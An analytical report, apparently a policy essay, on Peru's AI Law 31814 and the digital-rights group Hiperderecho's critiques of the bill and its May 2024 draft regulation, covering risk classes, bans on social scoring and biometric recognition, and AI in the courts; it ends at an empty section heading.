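# Hiperderecho's commentary on the regulations for Peru's AI law, 2023–2025

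## Peru's AI law and Hiperderecho's objections to the bill

Peru has had a general law on artificial intelligence since July 2023 and a regulation implementing it since September 2025. Law 31814 consists of six principles and five articles, most of them promotional. The regulation contains nearly all the binding requirements for developers and public bodies. Peru was the first Latin American country with a legal framework specific to AI, according to *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), a report from CELE, the freedom-of-expression centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. Hiperderecho, a Peruvian digital-rights association, asked Congress to reject the bill and later commented on the regulation.

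Hiperderecho is a non-profit group of lawyers and technology specialists who research human rights in digital settings and review public policy that could affect those rights. In May 2026, Peru's Congress asked for its opinion on another AI bill, with binding rules on algorithmic transparency and risk management (Congreso de la República, 2026).

Lucía León Pacheco, as Hiperderecho's legal coordinator, signed the letter against the 2023 law alone. She wrote *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024), Access Now and Hiperderecho's comments on the first draft regulation, with Rubiela Gaspar Clavo of Hiperderecho and Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo also wrote Hiperderecho's later work on the subject. In *¿Hacia dónde vamos con la justicIA?*, a study of AI in the Peruvian courts, they date the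 group's work from 2012.

Carlos Guerrero, a lawyer with a degree from San Marcos University, became Hiperderecho's policy director in 2014, according to Necessary and Proportionate's profile *Carlos Guerrero*. It is unclear how long he held the post. Before the law existed, he wrote about San Marcos's plan to use AI to monitor a remote entrance exam (Guerrero Argote, 2021). There is no known text or statement by him on Law 31814 or its regulation.

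### What a regulation may add to a law

Peruvian statutes often leave details to a regulation (*reglamento*), a decree that the executive issues without going back to Congress. Article 118(8) of the Constitution gives the President this power, provided the regulation neither contradicts nor distorts the law. Within those limits, a regulation can define terms, set procedures, assign tasks and specify what a general principle requires in practice. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2025) cites this article as its legal basis.

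The Presidency of the Council of Ministers (PCM), in effect the prime minister's office, drafted and issued the AI regulation. Its Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, or Digital Secretariat, already ran the state's digital policy before anyone proposed an AI law. *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR* (Vertiz Guido, 2022), a legal opinion for the state science council Concytec, described the Secretariat as having national rule-making authority over digital transformation, with a remit that covers companies, universities and citizens as well as public offices.

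### Law 31814

The law began as Bill 2775, by the congressman José Cueto Aservi. The full Congress passed it on 25 May 2023, according to a law firm's memo, PRCP's *Congreso de la República aprueba ley* (2023). A press note from the next day, Congreso de la República's *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), gives 104 votes in favour but attributes them to a committee, with the plenary debate still to come. Congress has 130 members and no committee close to that size, so the 104 votes must be the plenary's. President Dina Boluarte signed the law on 4 July. Some official documents also give that day as the publication date, but the gazette page, El Peruano's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), is dated 5 July.

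Article 1 sets the aim: to promote the use of AI within the national process of digital transformation, putting the person and respect for human rights first, in order to foster economic and social development. Before it, in a preliminary title, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) lists six principles:

- **Risk-based security standards.** The state promotes a risk-based approach to the use and development of AI.
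- **Plurality of participants.** Individuals, companies and institutions take part in the debate on AI policy.
- **Internet governance.** The state, the private sector and civil society develop the rules of the internet, each from its own role.
- **Digital society.** The state fosters digital security, trust, connectivity, talent, education and identity, and the use of emerging technologies for public welfare.
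- **Ethical development for responsible AI.** Ethics is the basis for working out who is responsible for what.
- **Privacy.** AI must not violate people's privacy and must operate safely.

Only the privacy principle forbids anything. The articles that follow contain no list of banned uses, no specific duties for developers and no penalties.

The Digital Secretariat becomes the national authority that directs, evaluates and supervises the use of AI and the promotion of its development. Its six lines of action all promote AI: wider adoption, professional training, digital infrastructure, open public data, ethical guidelines, and collaboration at home and abroad. The same office must therefore encourage the technology and police it. It must also report to Congress once a year and immediately tell the congressional intelligence committee of any serious threat to national cybersecurity.

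In article 2, Congress declared it of national interest to develop and use AI to improve public services, education, health, justice, public safety, digital security, the economy, inclusion, social programmes, national defence and every other economic and social activity in the country. Such a declaration is only slightly more than symbolic. Vertiz Guido relied on a Ministry of Justice opinion that distinguishes declarations obliging the state to move budget from those obliging it to improve people's lives progressively, and put the AI declaration in the second group.

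The regulation would come to depend on a "risk-based approach", in which the rules vary with the harm a use of AI could do, so a film recommender and a system for sentencing defendants have different obligations. The best-known version is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act bans a few practices, including subliminal manipulation that causes harm and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows high-risk systems in fields such as education, employment and justice only under strict requirements, and it specifies in detail which systems count as high-risk. For a few other uses, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and most remaining uses carry few duties or none. CELE finds that Peru's regulation follows the same general model, but with broader and vaguer categories.

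Law 31814, which Congress passed a year before the EU finished its own law, has none of that structure. The first principle in Cueto's bill was originally "supervised security", under which the state was to prioritize data security in public operations. In March, the business association ComexPerú (2023) asked the committee to delete this principle as vague and a threat to free enterprise, and to add risk-based standards, arguing that AI was too varied for uniform rules. The committee replaced the principle with risk-based standards just before the vote. It gave its reasons alongside a substitute text with the same title as the law, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023). The committee credited Cueto with the proposal and expected it to keep later rules in line with the nature and context of each technology.

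Business wanted the risk principle as protection against heavy, uniform regulation, but it became the main legal basis for bans and special duties. It can probably support these measures, within limits. A regulation that banned all use of AI in policing would be hard to reconcile with an article declaring AI for public safety to be of national interest. A ban on one narrow, dangerous use is easier to defend as an application of the risk principle.

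### The letter on Bill 2775

Hiperderecho set out its case against the bill in a letter to Diana Gonzales, who chaired the lead committee. Hiperderecho's *Comentarios acerca del Proyecto de Ley N° 2775/2022-CR* (2022) bears the date 25 January 2022, which cannot be right. Congress sent the bill to committee only on 23 August 2022, as recorded by Bernal Perez (2022), in *Opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR*, a second Concytec opinion that reproduces the original bill article by article. The letter discusses those same articles by number. Its real date is almost certainly 25 January 2023, with the old year typed out of habit. (The year in the bill's number is weaker evidence, since Concytec and ComexPerú both also wrote it as 2775/2021-CR.)

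León Pacheco's main objection was that the bill addressed no specific public problem. She spent much of the letter explaining that AI needs rules because it relies on personal data collected at scale and because an error in an automated decision is repeated for everyone the system affects. She cited the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had warned of systems that wrongly flag people as benefits cheats or possible terrorists. In her reading, the bill addressed none of these risks and mostly directed the state to do things it was already doing.

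Gonzales's committee partly answered this by calling the law a first step that would not cover the whole subject but would open the way. That proved fair, since the later regulation needed a statute as its legal basis. But Congress never identified the problem it was solving, and the enacted text is no more specific on this point than the bill. Hiperderecho argued that regulation must deal with the risks of AI, but it asked the committee to drop the bill and offered no replacement articles.

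The bill defined AI as an algorithm-based technology that can automate tasks, solve problems, predict behaviour and improve services "in favour of people". Hiperderecho's León Pacheco objected that the last phrase made benefit part of the definition of AI, and so hid the cases in which it does harm. Congress removed the phrase but still defined AI by its benefits, as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve welfare, support sustainable economic activity, raise productivity and help with global challenges. "Potential" is at least weaker than the bill's flat assertion. But the new wording, which the committee took from the OECD, reads more like a preamble than a definition, and apart from the word "emerging" it would also describe electricity. The useful change was a separate, neutral definition of an "AI-based system" that a regulator can apply: one that makes predictions,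 recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set, with varying degrees of autonomy.

Her criticism of the principles had less effect. Although the bill was about AI, its article 2 listed principles of "the process of digital transformation", several of them copied from Supreme Decree 157-2021-PCM, the existing regulation of the state's digital transformation system. The copied principle on digital society no longer mentioned digital government, and the one on internet governance no longer had the state, companies and civil society taking part on an equal footing. The letter slightly overstates this second loss, since the bill kept "from their respective roles" and dropped only the word for "equally". Congress retitled the list as principles for AI but left most of the content unchanged. It added connectivity, talent, innovation, education and identity to the digital-society principle,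 but restored neither of the missing elements.

In its letter, Hiperderecho also cited UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, adopted by member states in November 2021, and listed ten of its principles as missing from the bill. This was an overstatement, because the bill included principles on privacy and broad participation, and its aim mentioned sustainable and transparent use. The principles actually missing were proportionality, non-discrimination, explainability and human oversight of decisions. All four are still absent from the law, and they matter most to a person denied a benefit by an algorithm. The law comes closest to the letter's general outlook in its statement of aims, where Congress added "respect for human rights"; the bill had mentioned only putting the human person first.

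The objection to duplication had the most success. León Pacheco argued that the Digital Secretariat already had its leading role and needed no new list of functions. He saw no sense in ordering it to promote a national AI strategy when it had already produced a first draft of one. The Centre for Digital Innovation and AI also already existed under the 2021 decree. Congress cut the articles on the strategy and the centre but kept the one on the Secretariat, restating its powers in slightly stronger terms.

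Concytec, the science council, had also warned in an opinion forwarded by Bernal Perez that the Secretariat's new remit could duplicate its own. A proposed national computing centre, which the letter did not discuss, was also dropped. Vertiz Guido had called it unconstitutional because members of Congress may not create public spending, and ComexPerú thought it might overlap with existing centres.

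With hindsight, the strategy argument looks weaker than it did in 2023. The first draft was far from a finished strategy, and the PCM approved one, for 2026–2030, only in 2026, by ministerial resolution, according to the OECD's entry on the law, *Ley N. 31814*. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, describe Peru as the country that regulated first and put off its strategy and ethical guidelines, while Chile did the opposite. An article ordering the Secretariat to finish the strategy might have been of some use even if it was formally redundant.

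León Pacheco had objected to including policing, the courts and defence in the bill's declaration of national interest, because errors in these areas can be devastating and biased systems can end up treating whole groups as criminals. Congress kept all three in the law and added digital security. It also dropped the closing words of the bill's version, which had placed the person at the centre.

The same worry lay behind Hiperderecho's objection to the bill's explanatory statement, in which the sponsors cited the AI strategy of the police in Durham, England, as a success. Hiperderecho replied that the system's bias was widely documented and that reports by local civil-society groups led to its prompt suspension. The letter's human-rights section is footnoted with some care, but the letter gives no source for Durham, so legislators could not easily check the claim. Even without that claim,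 Hiperderecho had reason to worry about what "improving" public safety would mean, because the bill offered police AI as a model and mentioned no safeguard.

It is hard to show that the letter changed anything. In explaining the last amendments, the committee mentioned Cueto and the OECD, and ComexPerú had asked for both the risk principle and the OECD's language. Hiperderecho's main request, that the committee reject the bill, failed by a wide margin. Its substantive concerns about bias, human review and the use of AI by police and courts were left to the executive, which had ninety working days, until about mid-November 2023, to issue the regulation. The PCM published the first draft on 2 May 2024.

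## The May 2024 draft: risk classes and prohibited uses

The resolution releasing the draft, El Peruano's *Disponen la publicación del proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley N° 31814* (2024), gave the public thirty calendar days to comment on the draft and its explanatory memorandum. Access Now and Hiperderecho sent joint comments on 31 May, a day before the deadline. Their most far-reaching criticism concerned chapter III, in which the PCM sorted AI systems by risk and banned three uses.

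### Four classes, two of them defined

Article 14 divided AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, medium and low risk. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros defined risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Anyone classifying a system would have to consider at least the threat to "equitable treatment, transparency and fundamental rights". The Digital Secretariat would have up to a year after the regulation's publication to issue guidelines for assessing and classifying systems.

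Under the draft, a system could be high risk because of its use in any of nine areas: biometric identification and categorisation of people, the security of critical national infrastructure, education, hiring and dismissal, social programmes and emergency services, credit assessment, support for judges, health care, and many police and prison tasks. It could also be high risk, whatever its use, if it had no "mechanisms to interpret how it reached a given result".

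The duties for this class fell on the implementer, the draft's term for anyone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal activities. An implementer had to have an independent third party evaluate its risk controls. It also had to check its data for bias, keep automatic logs of each use for at least six months, and suspend the system if it found a significant risk that it could not manage any other way.

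The opacity rule could have covered far more than the nine areas. Much of today's AI uses large neural networks, and even their developers often cannot trace why a network produced a particular result. Depending on what counts as a "mechanism to interpret", a film recommender could have been put in the same class as software that screens job applicants, which would defeat the purpose of having classes. Access Now and Hiperderecho did not raise this problem, as they were more worried about the draft allowing dangerous uses than burdening harmless ones.

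Article 15 bans three uses as unacceptable. The first is changing a person's behaviour through subliminal or deliberately deceptive techniques, or by exploiting a vulnerable group, when this is likely to cause "considerable harm" to a person or the community. The other two involve systems that rate people's reliability by "quantifying their social conduct". Each is banned only if the rating has a detrimental effect and meets one further condition. The Secretariat could change the list of bans, like the high-risk list, by its own resolution, without a new decree.

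Access Now and Hiperderecho correctly objected that the draft listed no examples of medium- or low-risk systems, and they asked for criteria to classify systems nobody had foreseen. They also objected that belonging to either class had no consequences. This was overstated, because articles 18 to 22 required every implementer, whatever the risk class, to protect privacy, tell people that they are dealing with AI, explain significant decisions on request, work to reduce bias and open a channel for complaints. But the draft did not distinguish medium from low risk, so a shop with a customer-service chatbot would have had the same specific duties in either class, at least until the Secretariat's guidelines appeared.

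### The objection to regulating by risk

The two organisations objected mainly to the risk-based design itself. They argued that a government that regulates by risk bargains over human rights guarantees, because it starts from the premise that these guarantees must be balanced against other values such as innovation. They also thought that the exceptions in such laws show operators how to avoid the rules. An operator that wants to run a dangerous system can invoke national security or claim that nobody is likely to be harmed. They asked the PCM to abandon the design and base the regulation on human rights, with risk-reduction measures as a necessary addition.

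The Peruvian draft does not contain the exceptions for national security and migration control that they complained about. Their other example, bans that depend on harm, does apply to the draft, since all three bans in article 15 have that condition.

The other side of the argument is easiest to find in letters that two business groups had sent to Congress that spring. The groups were opposing Bill 7033, a stricter proposal with prior certification, a public register and compulsory liability insurance, so their arguments apply to the draft only indirectly. The fuller letter is *Comentarios al Proyecto de Ley No. 7033/2023-CR* (2024), from ALAI, the Latin American internet industry association. ALAI repeated the argument that business had made over the 2023 law, that AI is too varied for uniform rules. It added that some of the riskiest applications may also be the most valuable, and that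 withholding an imperfect system could be the worse choice if it outperforms current practice at a life-saving task. It also argued that organisations will invest more in safeguards if doing so lightens their regulatory burden, an incentive that a flat ban does not offer.

In *Carta N° 68-2024/DE/COMEXPERU* (2024), the business association ComexPerú relied more on the existing law. It argued that Congress had chosen to promote AI, so any further rules belonged in that law's regulation and should govern conduct, not technologies. Most of the draft's risk classes meet that standard because they depend on what someone does with a system, but the opacity rule does not.

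The Peruvian draft is less explicit about who assigns risk classes than a four-class bill that Chile's government presented in May 2024. Under the Chilean bill, each company would classify its own systems against an official list (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley*, 2024). Under the Peruvian draft, implementers were to take the measures appropriate to their system's level of risk. In practice they would have made the first judgment about that level, and they would have had good reason to choose a low class. This supports the "road map" complaint better than the national-security example does.

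The underlying disagreement is over whether a use of AI can be wrong when nobody can point to a harm. Suppose the police build a searchable database of the faces of people at a demonstration and never use it. The probability of harm is hard to estimate and its severity even harder, so a formula based on the two might well give a low score. Yet most people who care about privacy or freedom of assembly would say the police violated those rights as soon as they built the database. Article 14 mentions fundamental rights, but the draft still defines risk in terms of harm, a weakness that Access Now and Hiperderecho were right to point out.

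The objection supports a short list of absolute bans alongside the risk classes, but it is a weaker reason for giving up the classes altogether. Nobody was proposing to ban AI from hospitals, schools or recruitment, and a rights-based regulation would still have to decide which of those uses need an outside audit and which need only a notice to the user.

The two organisations also did not address the PCM's legal obligation to follow the risk principle in Law 31814. That principle does not require four risk classes, so a rights-based design with some risk management added might have been lawful, but they did not sketch one. Instead, they proposed amendments within the structure they had just asked the PCM to drop. This was a sensible fallback, and it contains most of their usable drafting. The PCM kept a risk-based structure, and its later memorandum adds case studies of Korea, China and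 Canada (León Pacheco, 2025, *IA en el Perú*).

Even the draft's three bans were open to legal challenge. In *Comentarios al proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley de Inteligencia Artificial*, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez (2024) reviewed the draft for the telecoms regulator Osiptel. They warned that article 15 amounted to a series of prohibitions, while restrictions on rights must first appear in the law itself. They raised the point in one paragraph and declined to pursue it. If they were right, a longer list of bans would have been more open to challenge. The problem looks more serious for bans on private companies than for bans on public bodies, since a ministry has no right of its own to score citizens and the executive can presumably tell its agencies what not to do.

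### Biometrics and crime profiling

Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted several uses moved from the high-risk list to the banned one. They began with the first item on the high-risk list, "biometric identification and categorisation of natural persons". The draft does not define these terms, so a scanner that opens an office door and a camera that searches a crowd for a face could fall into the same class. It is also unclear whether "biometric" applies to "categorisation". If it does not, the item could cover any software that sorts people into groups, including marketing software.

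Hiperderecho proposed defining biometric identification as using data on physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics to identify someone by comparison with an existing database. Biometric categorisation would mean using the same kinds of data to assign a person to categories that one can "reasonably infer" from them. Hiperderecho also asked for a ban on the worst cases, such as systems that claim to detect political preference, sexual orientation or emotion, and said the accuracy of these systems was impossible to verify.

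The second definition undermines that request. If nobody can reasonably infer a person's politics from a face, then a system claimed to do so is not biometric categorisation under their wording, and a ban on the practice would not cover it. Defining the term by what a system is claimed to infer would have solved the problem.

Hiperderecho was less specific about identification. It argued that identification directly contradicts the presumption of innocence, freedom of movement and privacy in some contexts, and asked the PCM to say which kinds it meant to allow.

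The last item on the high-risk list covers assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, and profiling people or groups based on past criminal conduct. The two organisations saw this as a clear breach of the presumption of innocence, because the authorities would treat certain kinds of people as criminals before any trial. They asked what data the profiles would use, and whether it would include sensitive data or prohibited grounds of discrimination. They argued that the data could come from any large source, public or private, accurate or doctored, whereas the authorities need a court order to intercept private communications. They also cited article 139(22) of the Constitution, which makes rehabilitation the purpose of punishment, and considered it incompatible with that aim to keep monitoring people who have served their sentences.

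Article 14 adds duties to uses that other laws may restrict or forbid. It does not itself authorise those uses, and the court-order rule would have stayed in force. Still, a police force could reasonably read a place on the high-risk list as permission to use a system once it had met those duties. The presumption of innocence is also a strong argument where a score helps decide whether someone is stopped, detained or convicted, because a person can hardly rebut a statistic about people who resemble them the way they could rebut evidence about their own actions.

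Access Now and Hiperderecho asked the PCM to treat everything in this item as unacceptable, but the item also covers detecting forgeries, checking the reliability of evidence, managing prisons and assessing who is at risk of becoming a victim. Detecting a forged signature does not require presuming anyone guilty, and assessing which women are in most danger from a violent partner may save lives. A ban limited to predicting whether an individual will offend would have met their objection without prohibiting the other uses.

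### The proposed article 15.1

For the bans themselves, the two organisations drafted a replacement. Their article 15.1 would have classed four things as unacceptable:

- **a)** AI systems that use subliminal techniques beyond a person's awareness.
- **b)** Systems that exploit, intentionally or not, the vulnerabilities of a specific group because of age, disability or any other reason that could lead to discrimination.
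- **c)** Systems meant to calculate or establish a "social credit record" by evaluating or classifying people on their physical, social or personal characteristics, or on their known or predicted personality.
- **d)** Any use of AI for the automated recognition of human traits in public spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and other biometric, physiological or behavioural signals, whatever the purpose.

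The article omits crime profiling, as well as categorisation by politics or sexual orientation except where point c or d covers it. Adopting it word for word would have left unmet two of the requests the organisations had made a few pages earlier.

Point a removes the condition of "considerable harm". The organisations argued that influencing people beneath their awareness always gravely violates freedom of thought and conscience and human dignity, whatever the result. They criticised the words "physical or psychological harm", which do not appear in the draft. The draft's actual wording is broader and would include financial loss or damage to the community. Their basic point still holds, because a victim of subliminal influence would struggle to prove any kind of harm.

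The new wording, however, does not mention deception, whereas the draft covered "deliberately deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. For example, the draft would have banned a chatbot that poses as a grandson in trouble and persuades a pensioner to send money, because it is deceptive and harmful. Since the chatbot uses no subliminal techniques, the replacement would cover it only through point b, as the exploitation of old age, and might not cover it at all if the target were a healthy forty-year-old. The Spanish text of point b is also incomplete, breaking off mid-phrase after "discrimination in accordance with".

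#### Scoring residents

The effect of removing the harm condition is clearest in social scoring. Suppose that a municipality gives each resident a reliability score based on noise complaints, unpaid fines and attendance at neighbourhood meetings. Under the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' draft, everything depends on what the municipality does with it:

- It files the scores away. Nobody suffers a detrimental effect, so there is no ban.
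- It moves low scorers down the waiting list for a public nursery. This is detrimental, and noise complaints have nothing to do with childcare. The draft bans it, because the social context is unrelated to the input data.
- It uses past noise complaints to refuse a household a permit for a street party that year. This is detrimental, but the data is relevant and the response arguably proportionate. There is probably no ban.
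- It refuses that household every permit for life after one complaint. The data is still relevant, but the draft bans the practice as disproportionate to the conduct.

Under the proposed point c, the municipality would break the rule in all four cases as soon as it began to calculate the scores. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that the mere intention to classify people by reliability violates fundamental rights. A practical argument that they did not make also supports the rule. A family may never find out that it lost the nursery place because of a score, and once a score is on file, other departments will want it.

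That result assumes that the municipality's score is a "social credit record", a term the proposal does not define. The proposal leaves out conduct, which was central to the draft, and refers instead to characteristics and personality. The municipality could therefore argue that an unpaid fine is something a person did, not a characteristic. The proposal also drops the draft's protection for groups, so it would not cover a reliability score for a whole neighbourhood unless the municipality built that score from scores for individuals.

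Under the draft, it is fairly clear that point c does not extend to ordinary credit scoring, even though lenders also classify people by how reliable they are and intend the result to disadvantage some applicants. The draft treats credit assessment as high risk but lawful, and a score based on repayment history uses relevant data. Access Now and Hiperderecho did not ask for credit assessment to come off the high-risk list, which suggests that they never meant to ban it. The word "social" also suggests that the ban does not cover credit scoring.

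The ban would therefore probably not apply to a bank that looked only at debts, income and past payments. It might well apply to one that also used an applicant's circle of friends, or a personality predicted from their online posts. Some people would welcome that outcome, but it would be an accidental effect of the proposal. The draft's tests of relevance and proportion, despite their loopholes, separated credit scores from social scores. If they were removed, the regulations would need a definition that made the same distinction, such as one limiting "social credit" to general ratings of a person carried from one area of life into another.

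#### Recognition in public spaces

Point d was new, because the draft's only provision on recognition was the high-risk item on biometrics, which allowed cameras that identify passers-by, subject to conditions. The organisations argued that such systems violate the presumption of innocence and have a chilling effect on society that is disproportionate to their purpose. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone being accused. People who expect a camera to identify them may stay away from a protest, a union meeting or a clinic.

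However, the article and the explanation beneath it describe different bans. The explanation covers recognising people from their biometric data in real time, while the article covers recognising any human trait, live or recorded, for any purpose. Read literally, the article would forbid a camera that detects when a passenger has fallen on a station platform, and a ticket machine that recognises speech. It might even forbid unlocking a phone with one's face on the bus, because the exemption for personal activities is part of the definition of an implementer, while article 15 bans anyone from using an unacceptable system.

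The narrower version in the explanation also has a gap. If only real-time recognition is illegal, the police can record a march and run the footage through a face database the next morning, which threatens demonstrators about as much as a live match would.

The two organisations could have largely solved this problem with their own definition of biometric identification, which requires comparing a person's data with an existing database. A ban on biometric identification in public spaces, live or from recordings, would have covered the march but not the station platform. However, they did not use the term in point d. The 2025 regulation adopted the real-time version of such a ban, with exceptions, according to a law firm's summary, Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025).

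## The May 2024 draft: who is bound, transparency and participation

Article 2 of the draft applied the rules to public bodies and state-owned companies without qualification. It applied them to civil society, citizens, universities and "the private sector" only "where applicable", under article 6 of the 2020 decree that created Peru's digital transformation system.

Access Now and Hiperderecho took this to include private companies and asked the PCM to name them explicitly, as the 2020 decree does, so that nobody could argue otherwise. They reasoned that a system is equally dangerous whether a ministry or a company runs it, so exempting companies would discriminate without justification. This argument is convincing for a public and a private hospital using the same diagnostic software. However, naming companies would not close the main loophole. A company can hardly deny that it belongs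 to the private sector, but it can claim that a particular article is not "applicable" to it, and the two organisations did not challenge that wording.

In their review for the telecoms regulator Osiptel, Obregón and Espinoza Chavez wanted the regulation to cover more than telecoms operators' administrative procedures, since operators already use AI in chatbots, call centres and network monitoring. But they doubted how far the PCM's powers extended. Officials may do only what the law authorises, while private parties may do whatever it does not forbid, and the reviewers described the Digital Secretariat as an authority that issues guidelines to state bodies. Concytec had read the Secretariat's remit more broadly in 2022. The reviewers asked the PCM to reconsider whether all the high-risk duties could apply to private firms. This is a harder problem than the wording of article 2, because Law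 31814 contains no specific duties for companies and a decree cannot extend the law's scope by naming them.

Coverage also depends on what counts as AI. The draft kept the law's separate definitions of AI and an "AI-based system", which Access Now and Hiperderecho found confusing. They proposed a single definition, adapted from the US standards institute NIST: a computational system that produces results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This would have replaced the draft's phrase "electronic-mechanical system", which describes software poorly. The Comunidad de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial para la Educación, a 447-member group within the university network MetaRed, relayed a member's request that the text cover more than learning-based and generative AI.

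### The implementer

The draft put most duties on the "implementer", a term that excluded only people using AI for personal activities. Access Now and Hiperderecho objected that this definition does not distinguish the organisation that deploys a system from the person who uses it, and that the PCM never explained what a personal activity is. A freelance accountant who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a client would be an implementer, and under article 20 she would need a "diverse and multidisciplinary" team to design, develop and implement the chatbot. Osiptel's reviewers also noted that this duty makes sense only for organisations.

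As the two organisations pointed out, the definition matches that of a deployer in the EU AI Act. That definition works in the EU because providers, importers and distributors have their own definitions and duties. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros defined only one role and gave it much of what the EU requires of the others. A clinic that bought diagnostic software would have had to ensure good practice in the design and selection of training data it had never seen. The clinic could instead have relied on a recognised certificate from an independent auditor, if the supplier had one, but Obregón and Espinoza Chavez warned that many AI applications have no such certificate.

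The Osiptel reviewers suggested replacing the term "implementer" because it sounds like a firm that assembles AI tools into a product. A new name would have removed some confusion but left the clinic with the same duties. Access Now and Hiperderecho made the better proposal, to define each actor and give each its own obligations, but they did not say which duties should move to whom.

They also wanted rules that varied with the type and size of company, since the draft seemed to be written for large firms. Article 20, for example, is worded as if every implementer had senior management and an operations team. Varying the rules by size is hard to reconcile with their argument about private companies. If risk does not depend on who runs a system, a ten-person start-up that screens job applicants can harm each applicant as much as a bank can. The EU measures they cited mostly avoid this problem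 by offering small firms help: priority access to supervised test environments ("sandboxes"), dedicated channels for advice, and lower fees for conformity assessments. Adopting priority sandbox access would have required another change to the draft, because its sandbox was open only to public bodies.

The draft set no deadline for systems already in use to comply. The two organisations contrasted this with Peru's staged introduction of electronic court files and with the EU Act, which allows six months for the bans and two years for most high-risk duties. They did not mention that the Secretariat had up to 180 working days to issue guidelines on supervision and transparency, and up to a year to issue guidelines on risk. Without a transition period, implementers might have had to comply before learning how the Secretariat would classify their systems.

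### AI in the courts

Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted the regulation to cover only administrative matters, not the work of judges. They saw a contradiction between article 2, which does not mention the courts, and the high-risk list, which includes AI that helps judges decide cases or interpret law and facts. They argued that an executive decree on judging could breach the separation of powers, and that the courts would need their own rules because they have their own aims and risks.

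The contradiction is doubtful. Article 2 takes its list of public bodies from the general law on administrative procedure. That list includes the judiciary, so the draft probably covered the courts, at least in their administrative work. The separation of powers is a more serious objection.

Yet the two organisations also asked the PCM to expand the same high-risk item with specific safeguards for AI that automates or assists judicial work, under close human supervision. The two requests conflict as written, because safeguards for judicial work would not bind judges if the regulation covered only administrative matters. They would be compatible if the second were a fallback, with the PCM writing strict rules only if the judiciary did not write its own, but the organisations did not present them that way.

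Which option is better depends partly on how the courts behave when left to themselves. Gaspar Clavo, who signed the joint comments for Hiperderecho, later investigated this with León Pacheco. In the December 2025 edition of their study, León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo describe six projects:

| System | Start | Task | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucuy Ricuy | 2021 | Speeding up protection orders in gender-violence cases | Abandoned unfinished |
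| Justo | 2022 | Drafting orders to close gender-violence cases when a party has died | Used in 13 court districts, now paused |
| Amauta.Pro | 2023 | Drafting protection orders | In production in northern Lima since September 2024 |
| Curia | 2025 | Drafting Supreme Court rulings | Unclear |
| Iudex IA | 2025 | Assessing civil claims and drafting a first order | Pilot in one Lima court |
| Mikuna IA | 2025 | Drafting orders that admit maintenance claims | Pilot in one Lima court |

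The joint comments of May 2024 described only modest uses of AI in the courts. They mentioned Justo, which does not rule on the merits of a case, and an AI laboratory at the Lima court whose stated aims did not include supporting decisions. But the neighbouring court of northern Lima had been building Amauta.Pro since August 2023. By February 2024 the tool could identify the type of violence and the victim's level of risk, which is hard to see as anything but support for a judicial decision. A 2023 internal report from the Lima court also recorded judges using ChatGPT, Perplexity and Bing to draft orders, including protection measures for victims of violence.

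Even the simplest of these tools had problems. Justo checks the parties to a case against the national identity registry, and the judiciary's IT department once recommended suspending it because the registry's data on deaths was unreliable. Wrongly recording someone as dead is a serious mistake in a case about that person's safety, although a judge has to review and sign each order. At a public demonstration of Amauta.Pro, presenters showed a complainant's name, address and identity number.

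León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo found no central plan for these projects and no clear way for the public to hold anyone to account. This makes it harder to defend leaving the courts outside the regulation until they write their own rules. León Pacheco and Gaspar Clavo seem to have dropped that position, since they treat the judiciary as bound by the final regulation and largely welcome the result. They also argue that the wording of the high-risk item put a tool that searches files in the same class as one that weighs evidence or proposes a ruling, which is a better reason for rewriting the item than the joint comments gave.

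### The public register

Article 8.2.d required public bodies to send the Secretariat a list of the AI systems they used or developed every quarter. The PCM would publish the lists permanently on its website, with at least each system's type, its intended purpose and the person responsible. Access Now and Hiperderecho welcomed this and asked for a proper public register, free to consult and in a format that computers can read. Each entry would also include:

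- the context in which the body uses the system, including the specific tasks it has delegated to it;
- up-to-date technical documentation, with the data used to train the system and the data it needs to run;
- the security measures in place;
- instructions that the general public can understand.

The machine-readable format may be the most useful addition, because a journalist could compare hundreds of systems, or see which ones disappeared between quarters, without copying entries by hand. Publishing security measures needs more care, since a detailed description could help an attacker and a summary would usually be enough.

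The case of Tucuy Ricuy suggests that the register should also record each project's status. The judiciary had contracted the University of Buenos Aires's AI laboratory to build the system for about 1.4 million soles. Work stopped in March 2022 after a dispute over the third of eight deliverables, by which time the first two had cost about 490,000 soles. In April the court in Callao asked to adopt the system, apparently unaware that it did not exist. A status field would have prevented this, but neither the draft nor the joint comments included one.

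Obregón and Espinoza Chavez would have gone further in one respect, by having the Secretariat collect and publish the information that article 19 required of all implementers, including private ones: the notice that a system uses AI, the explanation of its decisions, and the person responsible for them. Publishing general explanations would be useful, but the article also covers explanations of individual decisions, and a person refused a loan would not want the bank's reasons published on a government website.

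The joint comments paid less attention to labelling. Article 26 concerned systems that can create or alter text, images, video or audio in ways that mislead people. The two organisations objected that this wording confused generative AI with deepfakes and left out uses such as writing software. They did not object that the rule was weak, although the Secretariat would only "encourage" visible labels.

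### Explanations, liability and supervision

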